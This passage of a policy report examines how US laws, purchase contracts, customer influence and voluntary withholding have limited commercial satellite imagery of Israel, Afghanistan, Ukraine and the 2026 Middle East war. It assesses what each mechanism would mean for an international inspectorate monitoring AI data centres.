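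The archaeologists wrote to NOAA in March 2017, and by August it had agreed to review the limit. NOAA staff acknowledged that the research mattered to their work, according to the University of Oxford's *Scientists call for ‘open skies’ imagery over Israel and Palestine* (2018). But in October 2018 NOAA kept the limit, because it concluded that images finer than 2 m were not readily available from foreign sellers. In *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, Fradley (2020) recalls that the review took more than a year, while he and Zerbini had gathered their evidence in two weeks.

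NOAA did not publish a detailed account of its method. Al-Shabaka's *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel*, written by a campaigner against the amendment, argues that the review was circular, because the staff who tried to buy images were Americans and so were hindered by the amendment itself. This isn't quite right, since the amendment binds licensed operators, not American buyers. But if the staff dealt with resellers like those who had turned the archaeologists away, they could easily have concluded that the images weren't for sale anywhere.

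### The 2020 finding

Campaigners kept raising the matter at meetings of NOAA's advisory committee, and in 2020 NOAA reviewed the limit again, this time explaining how it did so. Brothers counted 12 companies in eight foreign countries that operated satellites with a resolution finer than 2 m and sold the images. She and her colleagues asked 16 operators and resellers for images of Israel. Five sold images finer than 2 m, seven did not, and four gave an unclear answer or none. The staff then obtained 12 sample images and measured each one's resolution twice to check the sellers' advertised figures. The measurements differed from those figures by about 6 cm on average, and the sharpest sample had a GSD of 0.4 m.

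Fewer than a third of the sellers had offered the images, so officials still had to judge whether the images were "readily and consistently available". In 2020 they decided that the images were, reversing their 2018 decision, though outsiders cannot compare the evidence behind the two decisions. Commerce set the new limit at the resolution of the sharpest sample. Its notice in the Federal Register (2020) applies the limit to both new and archived images, so operators could release sharper versions of pictures they had degraded years before.

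No later notice appears to have changed the 0.4 m limit. NOAA kept it when it removed other resolution limits in 2023, and Payload and NPR both still reported it that autumn. By then NOAA accepted, when sorting licences into tiers, that foreign companies sold images at 0.3 m, but the amendment's limit depends on which images of Israel are available. Brothers also kept a rule from the 2018 study that images do not count as available if the seller's own government restricts their resolution. Perhaps, too, nobody has asked for a new finding. Commerce invites the public to send evidence of finer images, and Morrison expected American companies to do so if a foreign seller published images of Israel at 0.3 m.

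Israeli officials opposed the 2020 change. Amnon Harari, then head of Israel's space programmes, said, "It's always preferable to be seen blurred, rather than precisely." A Defence Ministry official warned in Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020) that terrorist groups could use the images to pinpoint military and civilian infrastructure. The Times of Israel's *Israel reportedly worried as US allows higher resolution satellite imagery* described the same fear about sensitive sites.

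Israel is small and has armed enemies on its borders, and a recent, detailed picture could help them choose targets. Even when foreign companies sell such pictures, a limit on American ones leaves fewer sources, and the Kompsat-3A archive covered only a small part of the country. But the limit gave less protection than it seemed to once the French and South Korean archives covered all of Israel. Hamas could also get images from Iran, which has its own imaging satellites.

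Critics add that Israel's own mapping agency put good images of the country on its website, as the University of Oxford noted. Al-Shabaka takes this as evidence that the amendment does not serve Israeli security. That conclusion goes too far, because a government that publishes its own images can choose the dates and leave out what it wants to hide.

### Effects on archaeology and conflict research

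Zerbini and Fradley worked for a project that uses satellite images to record ancient sites across the Middle East and North Africa and to monitor damage to them. They had free images at a resolution of about 0.5 m for most of the region, but only 2 m for Israel and Palestine. That was enough to record new buildings and the spread of farmland, but not looting pits or small encroachments. They compared two images of one Palestinian site. An American image from August 2013 shows no sign of digging, while a French one from November 2013 shows round pits, probably dug by looters. Some of the pits may have been dug between those dates, but the archaeologists could not have identified them at 2 m anyway.

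People who study the conflict had similar trouble. Hagit Ofran of Peace Now, an Israeli group that monitors settlements in the West Bank, welcomed the new limit in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel flags security risk as US allows HD satellite images of Israel*. She said it was hard to tell "a new house" from "just a chicken coop" in the older images. Zerbini and Fradley thought the amendment was the most likely reason Human Rights Watch could not use detailed images of Gaza in its reports.

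UNOSAT, the United Nations' satellite analysis centre, used French Pléiades images to study war damage in Gaza in 2014, when the American limit was still 2 m. A buyer who knew the market could therefore get around the limit, but only for events from 2012 onward, because the French archive went back no further. By 2023 Korda saw no "huge difference" between the images he could get of Israel and of the United States.

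### What would a similar law do to images of AI sites?

No state appears to have passed such a law for AI sites, so this part extrapolates from the Israeli case. Congress could use the same wording to restrict images of another country or a list of places, and every American operator would have to comply, including the Tier 1 operators that are exempt from directives.

A law that covered a whole country would be easiest to write. One that covered only data centres would have to list them, and publishing the list would show an inspectorate where to look. If the government put the list in confidential licence conditions instead, the inspectorate could still find the blurred areas by comparing American images with foreign ones.

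The harm to an inspectorate would depend mostly on the resolution the limit allowed. A limit of 0.4 m would hinder it very little. At 2 m, it could still watch a large hall being built, but it would have trouble making out equipment. A cooling unit 12 m long and 2.5 m wide fills about 7 pixels at 2 m and nearly 190 at 0.4 m, so an analyst would probably need the finer image to count the units and estimate from them how much power the site could use.

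In principle, a limit tied to the foreign market would never leave American images worse than the best ones sold elsewhere, but it could lag by years, as it did from 2012 to 2020. During such a lag, the inspectorate would lose mainly the chance to check a foreign image against an equally good American one. It could try to shorten the delay by sending Commerce foreign images it had bought, as evidence of what was on sale. It could do less about a directive.

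The link would protect buyers much less if several states passed such laws. Suppose the United States and France each limited images of the same data centre to the resolution that foreign companies sold. Neither country's companies could offer finer images until the other's did, so both limits would stay where they started until a seller in a third country offered finer ones. If Commerce also kept its rule about foreign governments that restrict resolution, it would not count the French images at all.

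A law that copied all of section 1064 would restrict governments as well as companies. If American intelligence had a detailed image of a suspected violation, the US government could not publish it unless equally detailed commercial images of the site were already available. Giving the image to an inspectorate might also count as releasing it. If so, the inspectorate could neither buy a detailed American image of the site nor receive one from the US government.

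## How can a government limit images by buying them, or by being the main customer?

A government with enough money can keep images from other customers without a law or an order. It can buy exclusive rights to them, as the United States did with images of Afghanistan in 2001. It can also stop sharing images it has bought, as the United States did with Ukraine in 2025. And an operator that earns much of its income from one government has reason to do what that government asks, even when its licence doesn't require it. This kind of influence is harder to document, but an inspectorate would probably encounter it more often than the other two.

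### The purchase of the Ikonos images in 2001

In the autumn of 2001 Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could take images with a GSD of 1 m. The Colorado company Space Imaging had launched it two years earlier, and newspapers and broadcasters bought its pictures for $500 each, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American group that defends journalists' legal rights. Space Imaging's licence already gave the government shutter control over Ikonos. But on 7 October, the day American air strikes on Afghanistan began, the Pentagon instead used a purchase contract, through its National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), which supplied the armed forces with maps and satellite pictures.

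AFCEA's *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations*, an article from an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, sets out the main terms:

- Space Imaging would not "sell, distribute, release, share or provide" Ikonos images of the region to anyone else.
- The exclusivity covered every Ikonos image of the region taken since 11 September, almost four weeks before the contract took effect.
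- The contract was worth more than $1.9 million, and NIMA paid $20 for each square kilometre of images delivered.
- NIMA could pass the images to coalition forces, international partners and non-governmental organisations.
- The two sides could renew the contract every month.

*For Their Eyes Only* (Patterson, 2001) reported that NIMA also bought exclusive rights to all the time the Ikonos satellite spent over Afghanistan and a second, undisclosed country. Other customers therefore couldn't order new pictures of either country or buy recent ones from the archive.

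The $1.9 million for exclusivity was cheap by military standards, but it would have bought a news organisation 3,800 pictures at $500 each, more than any newspaper was going to buy. The images themselves could cost far more. Photographing all of Afghanistan once, about 650,000 square kilometres, would have cost $13 million at the contract price.

The blackout lasted at least three months. UPI (2001) reported on 7 November that NIMA had extended the contract by 30 days and would keep the images from the public until at least 5 January 2002, 90 days after the contract began. In *When Washington Closes the Shutter*, Kruczek (2026), a radar analyst and former US Air Force major, puts the total at about five months and says the deal outlasted the early part of the war, when independent pictures would have been most useful.

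### Why did the Pentagon buy instead of giving an order?

The contract came about partly because Space Imaging wanted to sell. Its chief executive, John Copple, told AFCEA that the company had started the discussions that led to the deal. The company and NIMA had been discussing since August, before the attacks of 11 September, how the agency could be sure of getting large volumes of images. By 1 October, the company could see that the agency was buying huge amounts piecemeal. NIMA wanted priority, and Space Imaging could offer a volume discount. UPI described the company as struggling, and Space Imaging's government affairs director called the deal "a wonderful business transaction", as Kruczek recounts.

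NIMA also had a use for the images. American spy satellites could take far sharper images, with a resolution approaching 10 cm according to FlightGlobal, but those were classified. The agency could show Ikonos images to coalition partners and aid organisations, and use them to build flight simulations for pilots who would have to fly low through the mountains. A shutter-control order would have kept the images from the public without supplying them to NIMA.

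NIMA could have bought priority and volume without exclusivity, leaving Space Imaging free to sell copies to newspapers, and it continued to buy from other companies on ordinary terms. FlightGlobal reported that the deal was designed to keep the images from third parties. The contract therefore seems to have been meant both to supply NIMA with images and to deny them to others, and the exclusivity clause makes sense only for the second purpose.

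An order would also have carried a legal risk. Critics had long argued that shutter control was a prior restraint on publication, and Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism* says the Radio-Television News Directors Association had promised to challenge it in court the first time the government used it. A purchase gave the association nothing to challenge, since Space Imaging had agreed to the restriction and was making money from it. A purchase was also simpler because NIMA could sign a contract itself, without the decision by the Secretary of Commerce that the 1994 rules required for an order.

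Journalists objected. Reporters Without Borders called the purchase "disguised censorship", and UPI used the phrase "checkbook shutter control". The criticism does not seem to have shortened the contract. A newspaper probably had no legal claim, because it had no right to buy from Space Imaging.

Foreign suppliers offered little help. FlightGlobal reported that the French government had forbidden Spot Image to sell images of Afghanistan and had become the only customer for them. Those images had a resolution of 10 m, too coarse to show a lorry. (NIMA's commercial imagery manager nevertheless told AFCEA that the agency was doing "business as usual" with its suppliers, including Spot, so France may have made an exception for an ally.) An inspectorate working in Afghanistan that autumn would have lost its best source because another government had bought the images, and the obvious substitute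 because France had banned its sale.

### Could a government buy up the market now?

NIMA needed only one contract because it had only one satellite to deal with. The American company DigitalGlobe launched a sharper one, QuickBird, on 18 October 2001 and expected to have it working by mid-January 2002. Planet alone now has more than 200 satellites. The defence analyst Todd Harrison, quoted by Kruczek, said in 2023 that buying up everything on the market had become "complicated and logistically difficult".

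Harrison was talking about a war zone, but an inspectorate might care about a single site. Suppose a government wanted to hide a data centre campus and bought exclusive rights to images of the 10 km by 10 km area around it. At the 2001 price of $20 per square kilometre, one image would cost $2,000, and a daily image from each of five operators about $3.7 million a year. Operators would surely charge more for exclusivity, but a large data centre costs billions, so the price alone wouldn't deter a government.

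The better protection is that every operator with a good enough satellite would have to agree to the deal, including those in rival countries. Making the offer would also show them all which site the government wanted to hide. A government could therefore buy all the images of one site, but this seems unlikely to work for long.

A large customer can also crowd out a small one without buying exclusive rights. A satellite passes over a region for only a few minutes at a time and can photograph only a limited area on each pass. According to SpaceNews, Ikonos could collect up to 200,000 square kilometres of images a day worldwide, so covering Afghanistan once would have taken its entire output for more than three days. If a government with priority fills the satellite's schedule during a crisis, an inspectorate has to wait for its images, even though the operator hasn't refused its order.

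### The suspension of Ukraine's access in 2025

In early March 2025 President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine and the sharing of intelligence with it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the United States also temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified images that the US government had bought. Ukraine got these images, many of them from Maxar, through an online platform run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (formerly NIMA).

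The United States could switch off Ukraine's access without changing anyone's licence or issuing a limited-operations directive, because it had paid for the images and controlled the accounts. Ukraine had no contract with the operator to enforce.

Ukraine could still buy images directly from American operators during the suspension, and it had other suppliers. In 2022 a Ukrainian charity bought the use of a radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE for the country's armed forces. But buying images could not immediately replace the free service. A new customer has to negotiate a contract, set up a way to receive the data and train its analysts on a different system, and most of that takes longer than this suspension lasted. News of the suspension came out on 7 March, and on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia, the United States agreed to resume sharing intelligence. Ukraine was probably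 without the platform for about a week.

Other governments took the episode seriously, though it was brief. According to Columbia Journalism Review, companies such as Vantor (formerly Maxar) saw more interest from governments that wanted their own "sovereign" space capabilities and data streams. A government that buys such a service from Vantor no longer depends on an American agency's account, but Washington still has other ways to cut it off, because Vantor operates under an American licence.

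An inspectorate could easily end up in Ukraine's position. The United States might offer it a free account, much as NIMA's 2001 contract let the agency share Ikonos images with international partners, and an inspectorate with a small budget would be tempted to accept. It could then lose access when it disagreed with the US government about something important, such as an American data centre. The free images would be a useful extra, but the inspectorate would need its own paid contract for any site it had to watch.

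### Restrictions by agreement, over Gaza and Ukraine

After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Planet and Maxar limited or delayed the release of images of the region. The US government does not appear to have ordered this. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the government has never formally used shutter control. Defense One reported, in the headline of an article that Kruczek cites, that the government would not tell companies to stop showing pictures of Gaza.

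The companies may have acted for their own reasons. An operator may hold back pictures without an official request because it fears they will help someone choose a target, or because it expects its largest customer would prefer a delay. Nathaniel Raymond, director of the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale, called limits of this kind "business as usual" when he discussed the much larger restrictions over the Middle East in 2026. He said the difference was that the public now knew about them.

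In May 2024, Ukraine announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with satellite companies, which it did not name, to limit the distribution of images of its territory because it feared that Russia could exploit them. Ukraine was only the country being imaged, yet it persuaded some foreign operators to hold images back.

Such memoranda usually aren't binding, so the arrangement depended on goodwill. Ukraine had plenty of it in 2024 because it was defending itself against an invasion, with the support of the United States and most European governments. A state that asked the same companies to hide a data centre in peacetime would have a weaker case. It could still argue that the images might help saboteurs or that they revealed trade secrets, and it might be a valued customer.

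The memorandum's main lesson for an inspectorate is that a request from the state being imaged can work even if that state has no formal power to enforce it. If the site were in the United States, the request would come from the US government, the operators' largest customer.

### How much do the operators depend on the US government?

Space Imaging's later history shows how much a government contract can matter to an imagery company. SpaceNews reported that in 2003 NIMA gave the company a five-year contract called ClearView, with a guaranteed minimum of $120 million over the first three years and a ceiling of $500 million. The minimum averaged $40 million a year, about 20 times the initial value of the Afghan deal. The agency then chose two competitors, DigitalGlobe and Orbimage, to build the next generation of satellites with its support. Orbimage bought Space Imaging in 2006.

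These sums have since grown. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) runs American spy satellites and now buys most of the government's commercial images. In 2022 it signed long-term contracts with Maxar, BlackSky and Planet. Maxar's was worth up to $3.24 billion over ten years, and BlackSky's up to about $1 billion. If Maxar earned the full amount, it would receive an average of $324 million a year, about 65 times what it would receive from an inspectorate that spent $5 million a year on its images.

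Planet began with a more civilian business, but defence and intelligence is now its fastest-growing line of work and expanded by more than 50 per cent last year, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Kruczek reports that Planet had record revenue of $81.3 million in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, and that it won a $12.8 million award from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency for analysing activity at sea. The award equals about 16 per cent of that quarter's revenue, though Planet may not earn it all in one quarter. Planet also set up an advisory board on defence and intelligence in February 2026.

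These figures give a sense of scale, but not the US government's share of each company's revenue. A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend, and Planet's defence customers include foreign governments, such as Germany's. An inspectorate could check the share at Planet and BlackSky, which are publicly listed, before choosing a supplier. US accounting rules require listed companies to disclose how much they earn from any customer that provides at least 10 per cent of revenue. The rules count the whole federal government as one customer. Vantor has been privately owned since 2023 and doesn't have to publish this information.

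Ollie Ballinger, an analyst who works with open sources, argues that requests from the US government carry weight with these companies because it is their largest customer. The Ukrainian defence site Militarnyi reports his argument in *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), a summary of an article he wrote with the journalist Zach Toombs. The argument is plausible even if no official ever mentions money, because the NRO decides whether to extend a contract and how much to order under it. A company that has recently embarrassed the Pentagon might reasonably worry about both.

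The government also depends on the companies. American agencies want commercial images because they can share them, and Ukraine's allies have relied on them heavily. If the government punished a supplier by ending its contract, it would lose some of its own supply. The companies also have support in Congress. When the White House proposed cutting the NRO's budget for commercial images, the House Intelligence Committee's bill for 2026 would have restored the money, according to Breaking Defense's *House Intel Committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys* (2025). But the threat of a smaller budget probably makes companies more careful, since they would be competing for what is left.

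An inspectorate will find a large customer's influence the hardest of these pressures to avoid. It can decline a free account and hope that nobody manages to buy up every operator. But if it buys directly from Vantor, Planet or BlackSky, its supplier will always have a much bigger customer to please.

### The House committee's proposal of 2026

Members of Congress now want to turn some of this informal influence into rules. The House version of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced on 9 July as H.R. 9624, went through the House Intelligence Committee on 20 July. The House Intelligence Committee's summary (2026) lists a measure to "enforce restrictions" on remote sensing companies under contract with the US government, to stop them giving the public "sensitive imagery that could harm national security". According to Militarnyi, the committee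 has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to draw up a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* concluded that the measure would effectively end the operators' ability to regulate themselves. That is probably true of Vantor, Planet and BlackSky, which could hardly afford to give up their government contracts. It may be too broad a conclusion for other operators, because the summary mentions only companies with government contracts, and an operator could in theory escape the measure by giving its contract up.

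A contract could bind operators that a directive can't, if they sign it. These include Tier 1 operators and foreign companies that sell to American agencies but whose satellites have no US licence. ICEYE, which has an American subsidiary, told Payload that it hoped the Director of National Intelligence would give operators "a seat at the table" in designing the oversight. Vantor said only that it was reviewing the bill.

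A contract might also have weaker safeguards. The procedure for directives requires a cabinet secretary's decision and calls for restricting the smallest area for the shortest period, but a contract need not do either unless the plan or the final law requires it. A company challenging a restriction in court would also have to explain why it had agreed to it in return for payment.

Whether the restriction covers sales to an inspectorate would depend largely on what counts as the public. A confidential sale to an international body might fall outside it. But some of the inspectorate's member states may be hostile to the United States, and the inspectorate may want to publish an image when a government denies a violation. An operator unsure of the rule would probably ask its contracting officer before selling, and the US government would then learn which site the inspectorate was interested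 in.

The measure may never become law, because the committee's vote is an early step and the House and Senate still have to agree on a text. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) notes that the House put major reforms to open-source intelligence (intelligence from public and commercial sources) into the previous year's bill, but the final version left them out. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence could write similar clauses into new contracts without waiting for Congress, as NIMA did with Space Imaging in 2001.

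## What happened to images of the Middle East in 2026?

American operators had been withholding images of the Middle East for months when the House committee took up its measure in July 2026. War began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf states. Planet first delayed its images of the region by four days, then by two weeks, and in April began withholding them indefinitely at the US government's request. Vantor also limited its images but denied that anyone had asked it to. The government does not appear to have given either company a limited-operations directive.

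### Two delays in March

In the first days of the war, journalists used commercial images to report damage before officials did. Columbia Journalism Review recounts that on 2 March CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details. Several news organisations also used Planet images to study a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed about 175 people, and concluded that the missile was probably American. President Trump denied it, but a US military investigation reportedly reached the same conclusion later, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

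On Friday 6 March, Planet told its customers that new images of "the Gulf States and adjacent conflict zones (not including Iran)" would reach its archive only after 96 hours. Customers normally got them within a few hours. Al-Monitor's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026) quotes the notice, which gave the safety of allied personnel and civilians as the reason. Authorised US government users reportedly kept immediate access, according to the Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian think tank, but an international inspectorate would presumably have had to wait.

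Planet then extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran. It notified customers on 9 March, although some reports date the change to 10 or 11 March. The note, quoted in CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026), covered "all of Iran and nearby allied bases" as well as the Gulf states and existing conflict zones. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reported that Planet's latest available images dated from 6 March for a zone running from Egypt to the Gulf states, Turkey and Djibouti.

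At this stage Planet insisted that it was acting on its own. It had consulted "experts inside and outside of government", but a spokesperson said that no government had directed or required the change (*Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, The Spokesman-Review). The company also told Payload that the decision did not result from a government request (*Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*). This is plausible, since Planet had held back its images of Gaza for 30 days during the earlier war there.

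### The request of April

Planet gave a new explanation on 4 April, telling customers by email that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery in the designated Area of Interest". Planet said it would comply and expected the policy to last until the conflict ended (Shakil 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Until then, it would release images case by case for "urgent, mission-critical requirements or in the public interest".

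Planet withheld images taken on or after 9 March. If it had been keeping to its 14-day schedule, customers could already see images taken up to 21 March, so it seems to have withdrawn nearly two weeks of images it had already released. An inspectorate that had viewed those images on Planet's website without downloading them would have lost access to them.

| From | Planet's rule for the region | Age of the newest image an ordinary customer could get |
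|---|---|---|
| Before 6 March | No delay | A few hours |
| 6 March | 96-hour delay, not including Iran | 4 days |
| 9 March | 14-day delay, including Iran | 14 days |
| 4 April | Indefinite withholding of images taken from 9 March | 27 days on 4 April, rising to 119 days by 5 July |

The ages in the last row assume that the customer got no images under the case-by-case rule. An inspectorate might well have persuaded Planet that its work was in the public interest. But it would have had to tell Planet which site it wanted to see, and probably why, then wait for a decision with no published criteria and no obvious way to appeal.

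The area also included the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which have both planned very large AI data centres. An inspectorate monitoring the construction of one of these data centres would have lost Planet's images for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What did the other operators do?

Vantor already reserved the right to limit who could order new images, or buy old ones, of areas where American and allied forces were operating or that adversaries were targeting. In March it confirmed that it was using these controls in parts of the Middle East. It had never given news organisations images of American or allied forces, but it promised not to delay images of Iran for journalists in its News Bureau programme. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Vantor's occasional releases of images from the Gulf stopped within days.

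Vantor's limits on ordering could leave permanent gaps, because its satellites mostly photograph what customers order. Planet collects images daily regardless of orders, so it can fill a gap later by opening its archive.

Accounts conflict on whether the government asked Vantor for anything, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. Its denial in *'It probably will start a precedent'* (Gohd, 2026) was slightly narrower, saying that it had not acted on "a specific U.S. government request". But a Washington Post investigation in May, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), reported that both Planet and Vantor had complied with government requests. Perhaps Vantor's own policy already did most of what officials wanted, so they had little reason to make a formal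 request. Or there may have been conversations that Vantor doesn't regard as requests.

Vantor describes its limits as its own policy, so buyers may still face them after the government's request ends.

Even less is known about the smaller operators. BlackSky declined to comment to Columbia Journalism Review, and ICEYE, Satellogic and Capella Space did not respond. In March, Payload had found no operator except Planet that had publicly announced limits. An inspectorate would have had to place orders with each company to find out which still sold images of the region.

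### How much access had returned by December?

Planet reopened its Middle East archives in early July, after nearly four months, according to SatNews. The company evidently had images to restore, so its satellites must have kept photographing the region. (SatNews called the episode "shutter control", but Planet had described a voluntary request.)

Other restrictions lasted longer. On 6 October, the image reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that it could not deliver high-resolution images or elevation models of certain "no-go security zones". The zones had been in place for about six months. Most were in the Middle East, but customers had also run into them in some parts of Europe and North America. The zones had "shrunk significantly" as tensions eased. Apollo Mapping did not name the operators concerned or publish a map, but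 offered to check customers' areas of interest. The zones in Europe and North America are worrying for an inspectorate because many large data centres are in those regions, though it is unclear whether any of the zones was near one.

In November Ollie Ballinger and Zach Toombs wrote in the New York Times that access had remained restricted for much of the year. Militarnyi, summarising their article, described Planet's access as partially restored. These accounts are hard to reconcile with a full reopening in July. Planet may have opened its archive for only some places, or it may have released older images while still delaying new ones. At least some recent images were available, since Abdel-Ghani's article of 12 November includes a Planet image of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September.

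It is unclear whether the restrictions had ended by early December. *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), published on 2 December by NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language news site in Israel, still described the companies as limiting access. But it retold the New York Times article and reported no new change, so it is evidence only about November. American companies probably still withheld some images of the region, though many fewer than in April. Ballinger has mapped the restricted areas, but the companies do not seem to have published a map themselves.

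### Could the images have helped Iran?

The case for the restrictions is that Iran was attacking American bases and could have used recent pictures to choose targets. By late April, Iranian strikes had killed seven American service members and injured more than 400. Planet told customers in March that it had "genuine concerns of use of Planet data over Iran".

A recent image could help an attacker in at least three ways. It could show where movable targets were. At Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, American forces repeatedly parked an E-3 Sentry, a radar and command aircraft, in the same place on an unprotected taxiway, and an Iranian strike destroyed it. Anyone with a series of daily pictures could have noticed the habit. An attacker could also use an image taken after a strike to decide whether to fire again. Finally, recent images could show which bases were empty. Mark Cancian,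 a retired Marine colonel, told the Washington Post that commanders may have tried to make emptied parts of bases look occupied.

Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company. This is only weak evidence that Iran had not, because it would be unlikely to reveal its sources and could have bought images through an intermediary. Some space specialists told Reuters that Iran could be getting commercial images from adversaries of the United States.

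Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, accepted the targeting concern and welcomed Planet's openness about the restriction, but he objected to its length. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," he told Columbia Journalism Review. "I'm not sure that the indefinite hold does."

Lair's argument is strong for the most obvious targets. Aircraft and missile launchers have usually moved within two weeks. Barracks and fuel depots haven't, but Iran could find those in pictures from before the war, and Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a think tank, thought it already had deep intelligence on fixed American sites. An indefinite hold would protect targets that appeared after the war began and stay in place for weeks, such as a relocated radar or a newly occupied building. It would also help with the kind of deception Cancian described. These benefits are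 real but seem too narrow to justify withholding everything from Egypt to the Gulf, and the government did not publicly explain why two weeks wasn't enough.

Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the Office of Space Commerce, doubted that the restrictions worked at all. According to Militarnyi, he said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places once American companies stopped. In May, the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying images to Iran. Iran also had its own images, and its state-affiliated news agencies had been publishing detailed pictures of damaged American bases since the start of the war.

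Losing access to Planet's images could still hinder an enemy that has some images from elsewhere, because few other companies photograph the same place so often. This is a fair defence of the first delays, when the newest images mattered most. It is a weaker defence of the April withholding, which also kept journalists from seeing pictures that were already four weeks old.

### Did the government want to hide something?

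Lair suspected that the indefinite withholding of images was "probably driven by embarrassing things" they had revealed about the war. Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager who co-founded the nonprofit satellite initiative Common Space, agreed that the withholding was less about protecting troops than about "restricting our own view of what's going on". Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, told Gohd that the measure seemed to affect the American public's understanding of the war more than it affected the battlefield.

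Some circumstantial evidence supports this. The images had shown more damage to American bases than the Trump administration had acknowledged, and they had contradicted the President about the school. Asked about the strike, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen". The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Abdel-Ghani notes that they reached areas where American forces were not officially stationed.

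However, the first delay left out Iran, so new pictures of American strikes there, including the one on Minab, remained available without delay until 9 March. A company or government that mainly wanted to hide those strikes would have started with Iran. Gaza and southern Lebanon might have been included to protect Israeli forces, since Planet mentioned allied as well as American personnel in its notices.

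An official could also have both motives, sincerely fearing for the troops and being glad that the pictures stopped. The Pentagon said that it did not comment on intelligence matters, and the National Security Council, the Department of Commerce and the intelligence agencies gave Columbia Journalism Review no explanation either. If the US government asked operators to withhold images of an American data centre for fear of sabotage, an inspectorate would have the same difficulty judging the motive and getting an explanation.

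### What did journalists use instead?

The most thorough substitute was the Washington Post's count of damage to American bases, published in May. It relied on pictures from Iran, which was a party to the war and had every reason to exaggerate. The reporters dealt with this in several steps:

1. They collected 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published, and confirmed that each showed the place named in its caption.
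2. They compared each image with pictures from Sentinel-2, a satellite in the European Union's free Copernicus programme, and with detailed Planet images where they could get them.
3. They accepted 109 images and set aside 19 because the comparison was inconclusive. They found no sign that Iran had manipulated any of them.
4. They searched the available Planet images separately and found ten damaged structures that Iran's pictures had not documented.

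They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites up to 14 April. Two outside analysts, including Lair, checked the work. Earlier counts had been lower. NBC News, for example, had cited research that found 100 targets at 11 bases.

The comparison worked because most of the damage was large. Sentinel-2's pixels are 10 m across at best, so a hangar 60 m by 40 m fills 24 of them, enough to show that something has happened to the roof. A radar dome 10 m across fills only one. Where the reporters had no detailed picture, they counted a single structure even if the Iranian image seemed to show several hits, so the true total was probably higher.

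Iran's choice of which pictures to publish is harder to correct for. Iran had little reason to show its misses. Cancian, who reviewed the pictures for the Post, saw "no random craters indicating misses" and concluded that the attacks were precise, but Iran may have left such pictures out. An inspectorate that accepted images from a suspect's rival would face the same problem. It could use independent low-resolution images to check that a picture was genuine, at least if the building was large, but not to learn what the rival had left out.

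Other journalists combined several weak sources. Bellingcat, an investigative group that works with public data, used radar data from Sentinel-1, another Copernicus satellite, to map damage in Iran and the Gulf. For New Lines Magazine, Chris Osieck and his colleagues investigated Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran by modelling the smoke plumes and the wind. They used weather and environmental satellites and social media videos they had geolocated. When the magazine needed more detail, it bought images from Airbus, which charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image. Some researchers turned to resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany.

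These methods worked for many large subjects. Reuters used Copernicus images to find a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometres near Iran's Kharg Island, and the New York Times used them to show how much of southern Lebanon's towns Israel had destroyed. But people are too small to make out in such images. Columbro (2026), in *Se si spengono i satelliti*, cites the Economist journalist Joseph Clark, who pointed out that nobody could use them to count the crowds at aid points in Gaza.

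The substitutes also took time. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick said the blackout removed independent checks in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people were still arguing about what had happened. Carlos Gonzalez of Bellingcat said even the two-week delay mainly made his team less certain. It could still publish, but it had to qualify its findings until an image became available.

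Planet was even harder to replace as a way of finding things. Logan Williams of Bellingcat said that its wide and frequent coverage had helped his team discover new stories and follow ships that hid their positions. One picture from Airbus may be enough for an investigator who already knows where to look, but nobody can order a picture of a place they don't know about. An inspectorate would have a similar problem if it had to search for undeclared data centres as well as watch declared ones.

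Even the free European images were subject to American influence. Columbro, again citing the Economist, reports that in July Copernicus delayed its images of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours after a request from the US government. Copernicus agreed even though it is a public programme that doesn't need an American licence or American customers. This seems to be the only such case so far, and a day's delay would hardly matter to someone monitoring a construction site.

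### Why was a request enough?

Planet had to consider its government contracts. If some of its satellites are in Tier 2 or 3, which seems possible, it also knew that refusing might lead to a directive.

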